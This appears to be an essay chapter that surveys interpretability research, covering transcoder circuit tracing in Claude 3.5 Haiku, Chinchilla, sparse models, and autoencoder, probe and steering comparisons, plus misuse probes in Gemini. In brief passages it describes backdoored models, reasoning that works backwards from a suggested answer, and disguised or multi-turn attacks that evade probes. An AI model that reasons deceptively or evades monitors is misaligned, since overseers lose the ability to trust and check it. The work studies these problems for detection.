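An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model gets from one point to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders to study that step. A transcoder imitates one of the model's MLP blocks, the parts that transform the information at each position separately. It learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a wide layer in which only a few features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and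 every later one. Its loss has the same two parts, with the reconstruction error summed over all the layers.

Replacing the original blocks with the transcoders gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy continuations did not inflate the figure. A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so when they study a prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add an "error node" at each layer and position to supply the difference between the transcoders' output and the original's.

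The corrected replacement reproduces the original output exactly, but this is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes absorb everything the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The same review describes circuits built from features in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the readable features depended on error nodes that nobody had interpreted.

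Researchers next draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each edge is the strength of one feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to another. If a "Dallas" feature had a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions add up. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand until they can follow the steps from prompt to output.

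This explanation describes the replacement model, so the researchers must finally test it on the real one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they inhibited the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

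They chose their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not fit their explanation to the results. But the tests are much coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features, trying several layers and keeping the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the replacement model with the original more systematically. One layer after a disturbance, the two models responded similarly (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

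Cross-layer features can also make a computation look simpler than it is. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph was easier to read, but it did not show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, as the longer graph did. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is less accurate.

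### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Before transcoders, researchers traced circuits through whole attention heads and MLP blocks, as Chen and colleagues later did for flattery. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried this on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The results were mixed, although Hendrycks and Hiscott include the study in their list of disappointments.

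To answer a multiple-choice question, Chinchilla has to identify the right answer and then produce the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how it does the second step, on six topics where it performed well. Smaller models in the same family could not do this step. The 7-billion-parameter version did better than chance when scored on the text of the answers, but not when it had to give a letter.

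Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of about 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. So existing tools could find the final stage of a circuit in a model hundreds of times larger than the ones people had studied before.

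The 80% is a share of the direct positive effect on the answer, so it excludes components that work against the answer and earlier ones that act through others. The two components with the largest direct effects had noticeably smaller overall effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain.

Explaining what the components were doing proved harder than finding them. The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. The researchers could compress the signals these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the dimensions stood for "the nth item in a list". If so, the compressed signals should still work when the options have other labels, but with random capital letters they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seemed to rely partly on a general representation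 of list position and partly on something specific to A, B, C and D.

This failure matters for safety. The explanation fitted the prompts the researchers had used to develop it, but a small change in format exposed its limits. They found this out because they had a specific hypothesis and could easily construct a test that should break it. For a vaguer concept such as deception, it is much less clear what test would be equivalent to changing the letters.

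### What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a study of Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They used a dictionary of 30 million features and reported case studies of arithmetic, translation, refusals and several other behaviours.

When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, the researchers found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break before the second line began. They had expected the model to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that position, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same intervention at any other position had no effect. A reader could not have told from the finished poem whether the model had planned the rhyme.

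In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a hard calculation and a suggested answer. Its written working looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to a step that would produce it. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. They note that they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case doesn't show that the method would catch such reasoning without one.

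Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and they rightly describe the published cases as existence proofs. The California swap is good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate "Texas" step, but it doesn't show how often the model reasons in steps like this. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

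Success on a quarter of prompts doesn't mean that the researchers explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. They didn't draw their prompts at random from real use, they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and even a successful graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A negative result is even harder to interpret. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or the dictionary lacked the right features.

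The graphs also fail more on some questions than on others. They show what information attention heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the label "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised that this option was right. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find features that seemed to mark the correct answer, and much of the mechanism remained a guess. Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained a similar step in Chinchilla two years earlier with simpler tools, so the newer method gives finer detail on some questions but less on others.

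More worryingly, the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused when a user asked, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing malware, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since transcoders are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data. But people trying to get round a model's restrictions often write that kind of text. If this example is typical, the missing three quarters of prompts will include a disproportionate number of those that a safety team most wants to understand.

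Researchers can also mislabel features. Addition is unusually easy to check, because they can run a model on every pair of two-digit numbers and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from example text alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They expected the problem to be much worse for features connected with refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

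Anthropic released circuit tracing tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and researchers from five organisations published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features. This makes it unlikely that the whole approach depends on something peculiar to Anthropic's models.

Improvements to the transcoders have been more modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. Its best design scored 0.902 for completeness, the share of input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. It scored 0.617 on the stricter replacement score, which is higher for explanations that run from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. A simpler design scored 0.894 and 0.577. Both scores also rest on the assumption that people can understand a path through features, and the labelling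 mistakes in the work on addition show that this isn't guaranteed.

### Training a model to be readable

The difficulties with Haiku come partly from explaining a model through an approximation of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided the approximation by training models that are easier to read. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the model had little room to spread a concept over many connections.

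The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which confirmed that the model needed it.

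The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether they are single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second neuron. This is very close to what people usually mean by understanding a mechanism, closer than the pruned graphs for Haiku.

The circuit for nested lists was more useful, because knowledge of the weights let researchers predict an error on inputs that nobody had tested. The model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A behavioural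 tester might also have tried longer lists, but would have had no particular reason to.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. They say weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also had trouble growing the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. These limits make the approach impractical for a developer's next commercial model.

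Two lines of work try to make the approach more relevant to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and reported preliminary results. But a sparse model can match an ordinary model's activations without computing them in the same way, which would bring back the original problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the individual surviving weights in sparse models, but not of the weights in ordinary ones. The readability therefore seems to come from the unusual training, and there is no sign yet that it carries over to the models people use.

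### Three explanations of one small network

Even in tiny networks, it can be hard to know when an explanation is correct. Nanda's network for modular addition, which used Fourier transforms, performed one kind of group operation. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of rearranging five cards. There are 120 such rearrangements, so a network that learns to combine any two of them has only 14,400 possible inputs. Three teams in succession explained how small networks do this, and each revised the previous account.

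*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the two combined. To test a possible answer c, the network in effect multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, the matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum. The network gives the highest score to the answer with the largest diagonal sum. The team supported this account with evidence from the weights, the activations and experiments that removed parts of the network.

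Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reported a different algorithm. In their account, neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share a feature, such as moving the first card to third place. If b moves the first card to third place and a moves the third card to fifth, then b followed by a moves the first card to fifth. This reduces the possible answers from 120 to 24, and a few more such facts identify the right one.

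Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to bring them closer together. They also set a harder test: someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than trying every question. Neither earlier explanation gave a meaningful guarantee on its own. Their new explanation gave one about three times faster than trying every question, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The explanation may still be right for the other networks, but nobody has shown that it is complete for them.

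These researchers studied networks with one hidden layer, on a task with an exact mathematical description and only 14,400 possible inputs, all of which anyone could check. Even under these favourable conditions, a competent team published a plausible algorithm, with experimental support, that others found reason to replace within a year or so. For Haiku, there is no complete list of inputs and no mathematical theory of what the right answer should look like, so it would be surprising if the detailed accounts of its circuits lasted longer.

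But claims about large models are often less ambitious than claims about small ones. The claim that Haiku uses a Texas step on this prompt could remain true even if the explanation of how it represents Texas changed many times, just as all three teams agreed that their networks had learned something about the structure of the group. I would put more weight on a coarse claim confirmed by an intervention on the real model than on a full diagram of an algorithm.

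### The price of an explanation

The labour is easiest to estimate for Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. If that means three hours, failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and a quarter of attempts succeed, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. Examining 1,000 prompts would take one person roughly a year and a half and leave about 750 unexplained. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of their three circuits, even though they had trained the models to be readable.

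Longer texts make this worse, since modern models write thousands of words of reasoning. Anthropic expects to need better methods and perhaps help from AI systems. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping of features, one of the slowest manual steps. It tested only one model on 15 reference graphs and ignored where in the text and network each feature occurred, so the result is early, but it addresses the right problem. If software could do most of the reading, the work might take far less than 12 hours, though people would need some way to check the software's labels.

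Computing is a separate cost, and a laboratory pays most of it in advance. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text. At an assumed $3 an hour, the two would cost about $630 and $11,500.

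The largest Haiku dictionary had six times as many features as the one in the larger Gemma estimate, and was trained on about five times as much text. If the computing required grows in proportion to both, a dictionary of that size would take around 120,000 hours, or some $370,000, even for a model the size of the larger Gemma. A big laboratory can easily afford this, but many university groups can't. Researchers can reuse the dictionary for any number of prompts, but they would generally need to train another for a new model.

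Some mechanistic questions take less work. Chen and colleagues traced flattery to particular attention heads without training a dictionary. Anthropic acknowledges that other methods can analyse the problems in its case studies, and often have, but argues that its "microscope" reveals things nobody would have guessed. The planned rhymes are a good example. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think that discoveries are the best measure of the method's value. For somebody dividing a research budget, though, a discovery counts in favour of circuit tracing only if a method that takes less work would probably have missed it. To test this, they would have to give another team the same question and the same number of hours, but only probes or behavioural experiments.

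## Representation-level methods tested against simple baselines

In early 2025, three teams published comparisons of roughly this kind. They tested sparse autoencoders, rather than complete circuits, against methods that take far less work, such as training a simple probe or putting an instruction in the prompt. The autoencoders mostly did worse. In one comparison, nearly every other method that alters a model's activations also did badly, including one from the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

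### Finding a direction and using it

Difference-in-means is the simplest way to find a direction for a concept. The researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, records the model's activations on both at one layer, and subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first. MacDiarmid and colleagues used one text in each group to expose the backdoored models.

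Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a researcher wants a direction for flattery. Two flattering responses give (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average (6, 5). Two plain responses give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

She measures the concept by taking the dot product of an activation with the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The flattering responses score 6.4 and 9.2, and the plain ones 2.6 and 3.0. A threshold of 5.3, halfway between the two averages, separates the two groups. A new response with the activation (4, 5) scores 6.2, so she would flag it as flattery.

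To steer the model, she adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. Adding 5 times the direction to the plain activation (3, 1) gives (7, 4), which raises its score from 3 to 8. Subtracting the direction would push the model the other way. Adding 50 times the direction gives (43, 31). This is far from any activation in the example, and the model may no longer produce sensible text.

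A linear probe also uses a direction. It converts the dot product into a probability, and training adjusts the direction until the probabilities fit the labels. The resulting direction can be good for reading but bad for steering. Suppose flattery adds 2 to the first number and doesn't affect the second, while the length of the text shifts both numbers equally. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the effect of length and leaves 2 for flattering texts and 0 for the others. Steering with that direction would change the second number as much as the first. Difference-in-means would give (2, 0), the change that flattery makes, as long as the two groups of texts have the same average length.

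Researchers had been training linear probes since at least 2016, and some were already adding directions to activations before Zou, Phan and colleagues gave this approach a name and a rationale in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They compared mechanistic interpretability to the view in neuroscience that thought results from connections between individual neurons. They favoured a rival view, which starts from activity patterns across populations of neurons, and argued that it had shown more promise for complex phenomena. They divided their approach into reading and controlling representations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the same division to survey later work.

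Zou and colleagues' basic reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), needs no labels. The researcher prompts the model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, a text contains, records the activations, and finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. By making models more honest without using labels, Zou and colleagues improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the model, the best result at the time. This made top-down methods look like a way to get some of the benefits people hoped for from reverse engineering with less work.

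### Harmful requests that the dictionary missed

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, but had no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were going to help with ambitious goals later. In an experiment published in March 2025, they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training.

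They expected autoencoders to do well on this task. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up coincidences in its training data. A probe that sees only a few meaningful features from an autoencoder should have less opportunity to do this and so work better on new data.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary ones from another. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The team measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

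An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. No single autoencoder feature matched it, even on the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the familiar data but did clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

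One reason is that autoencoders lose information. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. It scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data.

This doesn't fully explain the result. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, which a linear probe can combine. Or it may have a clear concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn. Smith and colleagues ended up unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new data. If it might not, the result is still a good reason to use linear probes for this task, but it is weaker evidence about how well the autoencoder captured the model's concepts.

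The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, the team found one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final test. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe would presumably have relied on these differences and done worse on new data.

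Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to be a game-changer soon, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They based this on several negative results that had appeared at about the same time, and considered their own experiment too little to justify a change of direction by itself.

### A wider test of probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these results. It compares probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence logically follows from another. It tests five standard methods against probes trained on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers.

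The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another, first with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and then without them. This prevented them from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the final test. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

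They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured meaningful features. The autoencoders gave no average gain when the researchers cut the number of training examples or made one answer rare. Ordinary logistic regression still did better when some examples were mislabelled, and did better overall on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. A researcher who looked only at English examples would have thought she had found a feature for living rooms.

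Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a biology task. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value on 60 datasets, the share of tasks on which autoencoders beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a better baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

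The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Both studies also relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with autoencoders from another group. They also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that the newer ones did only slightly better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

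### Five hundred concepts and a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested control as well as detection. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and used a language model to write examples of each. Every method that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The generated examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the examples for one concept cost under a cent, far less than training a dictionary.

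In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while including the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The table shows averages across two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

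| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
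| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection scores are evidence against autoencoders, but not against other methods that use a model's internals. Difference-in-means and linear probes did slightly better than asking a separate language model whether the concept was present. Much of the autoencoders' difficulty was in finding the right feature. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the autoencoders' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

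But counting words scored almost as well, without using anything from inside the model. Many of the concepts must therefore have been easy to recognise from vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues say that the published labels tend towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. We can learn little from good scores on this test about whether a direction could track something like deception, which has no standard vocabulary.

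Prompting steered the models better than every internal method, and only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, came close to fine-tuning. The gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting averaged 1.07, up from 0.71 in the smaller one, while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect the internal methods to catch up as models get better at following instructions.

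LAT's poor scores are awkward for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the approach they want researchers to adopt was introduced with LAT as its reading method. The test setup may partly explain the scores, since Wu and colleagues applied LAT to ordinary instructions and answers without first asking the model to think about the concept, as Zou and colleagues did. Still, difference-in-means worked far better on the same data. The linear probe was even worse than LAT at steering, despite its excellent detection score, which would make sense if its direction included things that merely help to tell the two groups apart.

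Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test underestimated autoencoders. They matched features to topics using the tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the best matches. For several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but overall they still steered it less well than prompting did. When the researchers instead used random features with their published labels, their results were roughly as poor as those Wu and colleagues had reported.

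This is good evidence that bad labels had hidden some useful features. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study instead of running it on their own topics. Those topics may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also selected features that had clear matches, while a developer usually starts with a behaviour to change, and the dictionary may not contain a feature for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

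### How far steering carries over

Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train models to follow instructions. But its success doesn't help researchers determine whether a model is cooperating. Steering can also serve as an experiment, because if adding a direction to a model's activations produces the expected behaviour, the direction has some causal connection with that behaviour. A successful prompt could not establish this connection. Auditors have also used steering to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested.

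For all these purposes, researchers need to know whether a direction has the same effect in a new situation, and AxBench gives some reasons to doubt that it does. Difference-in-means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of the larger model but only 0.158 at layer 31. For every method, steering harder made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength separately for each concept, then tested it on similar instructions with answers of at most 128 tokens, so even the better scores don't show that one setting would work through a long conversation or against a jailbreak.

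An intervention can also pass the obvious tests and still have unexpected side effects. In the interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a method that edits a model's weights to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, which suggested that its knowledge had really changed. But if a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The edit had apparently made Rome so prominent that it overrode other facts. Although this method edits weights, adding a steering vector at every token could cause similar errors.

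Nanda makes a similar complaint about "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. He says researchers should call it knowledge suppression, because the methods usually add something that blocks the knowledge without erasing it. Someone with full control of the model can then remove the block quite easily. Hendrycks and Hiscott count forgetting among the successes of representation engineering, so this objection applies to one of their main examples. The objection matters most for models with published weights, because the developer can't stop anyone from trying to remove the block.

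### Probes in a commercial model

Methods that read a model's representations have a better record than methods that steer them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe costs over 10,000 times less than having a second language model read every request. The work has informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini. The paper also cites work by Cunningham and others in 2025 and 2026 that found probes promising and cheap for detecting misuse and jailbreaks.

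The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt, missed 99% of attacks that the researchers had hidden in very long prompts, typically with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. Averaging makes such misses almost inevitable in prompts this long. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and the other 899,980 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.9999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt.

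Using the highest score instead of the average addresses this problem but gives harmless text many more chances to set off an alarm. One such probe missed under 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training an existing type of probe on long prompts instead worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

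To compare methods overall, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a monitor that constantly interrupts people would be useless. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts gave 2.04%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 2.21%. The cheapest Gemini model, 2.5 Flash Lite, did worse than the probe, at 3.71%.

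The probe was much weaker against disguised requests. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. The two can be combined so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the error was lower than either achieved alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a combination can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, though, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

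This is a success for representation-level methods, and a safety team could use the probe today. But a language model that only read the text made slightly better decisions, so the probe's advantage was that it needed little compute. Because the attacks were visible in the prompts, the result is not evidence that probes can detect what a model's text does not reveal.

It also depended on experts who could say which requests were attacks. No one has comparable labels for deception that arises without anyone planting it. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found linear probes better than autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. That result helps in choosing between the two kinds of probe, but training either one still requires examples of deception.

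### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

People who still favour sparse autoencoders can reply that all these comparisons tested the wrong ability. To train a probe or subtract two averages, a researcher must already know what she is looking for. An autoencoder learns its features without labelled concepts, so it might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. A test with known labels can't measure this ability, which may matter more for safety than a small difference in AUROC.

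The question marks that Smith and colleagues noticed are a modest example. They say that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have found the problem without reading through the data. They are still keen on using autoencoders to explore mysterious failures, though they no longer prioritise improving them.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best features responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature for bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels, often because the labels were wrong. By a majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

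However, the researchers later found that they could have made both discoveries with ordinary logistic regression. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was most active on punctuation. So the autoencoder was more convenient, because someone had already labelled its features and put them online. Its advantage was more substantial on the grammar task, where its single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

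An autoencoder can also separate many influences on a decision that a probe merges into one direction. This is a good reason to expect an autoencoder to find things that a probe would miss, but these examples don't confirm it. They also concern faults in datasets, not unexpected goals or knowledge in a model.

Discovery also depends on the labels, which software usually generates from texts on which a feature is active. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.989), but its label described it as names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone searching the dictionary for Italy would have missed it. A dictionary is also an incomplete list of what the model represents, so failing to find a worrying feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

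### Translating activations into sentences

Some newer methods try to avoid the dictionary by having a language model describe activations directly. Barez and colleagues cover methods that use the model to explain its own activations, and others that fine-tune a language model as an "activation verbaliser". An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions about a given activation. A researcher can ask it, for example, whether the model is thinking about being tested, instead of training a new probe for each concept.

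A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given questions about them. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it produces a passage of text instead of a list of features. The text can express a complicated thought that no single feature represents, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

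The main objection is that the translator can describe things the activation doesn't contain. The developers of natural language autoencoders warn that it might do this by drawing its own inferences, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. Language models are very good at guessing what usually goes together, so if an activation shows that a user has asked about fainting, the translator might add that the model intends to recommend a hospital because that would be a sensible reply.

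The reconstruction test only partly guards against this. Suppose the description mentions a medical question and also claims that the model plans to flatter the user. If mentioning the medical question is enough to rebuild the activation fairly well, training does little to discourage the translator from including the claim about flattery, even if it is false. The description can therefore score well when the only part relevant to a safety team is made up.

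An obvious baseline is a language model that predicts what the other model is thinking from the prompt alone. If its predictions are as accurate as the translator's descriptions, access to the activations has added nothing. A researcher could also treat the description as a hypothesis. If it mentions a plan to flatter, she can write prompts with and without a reason to flatter, compute a difference-in-means direction, and see whether subtracting it changes the answer. The translator would then be suggesting a concept she had not thought to look for, as people hoped sparse autoencoders would, and she could test it with a few dozen prompts.

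## Behavioural experiments on models

A behavioural experiment tests an explanation of why a model does something, whereas a benchmark score shows how often the model did it on a fixed set of questions. A few dozen prompts can test an explanation only if the researcher varies them in the right way. She states what she thinks causes the behaviour, changes only that, and compares the result with a control condition in which it is unchanged. She runs each condition many times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

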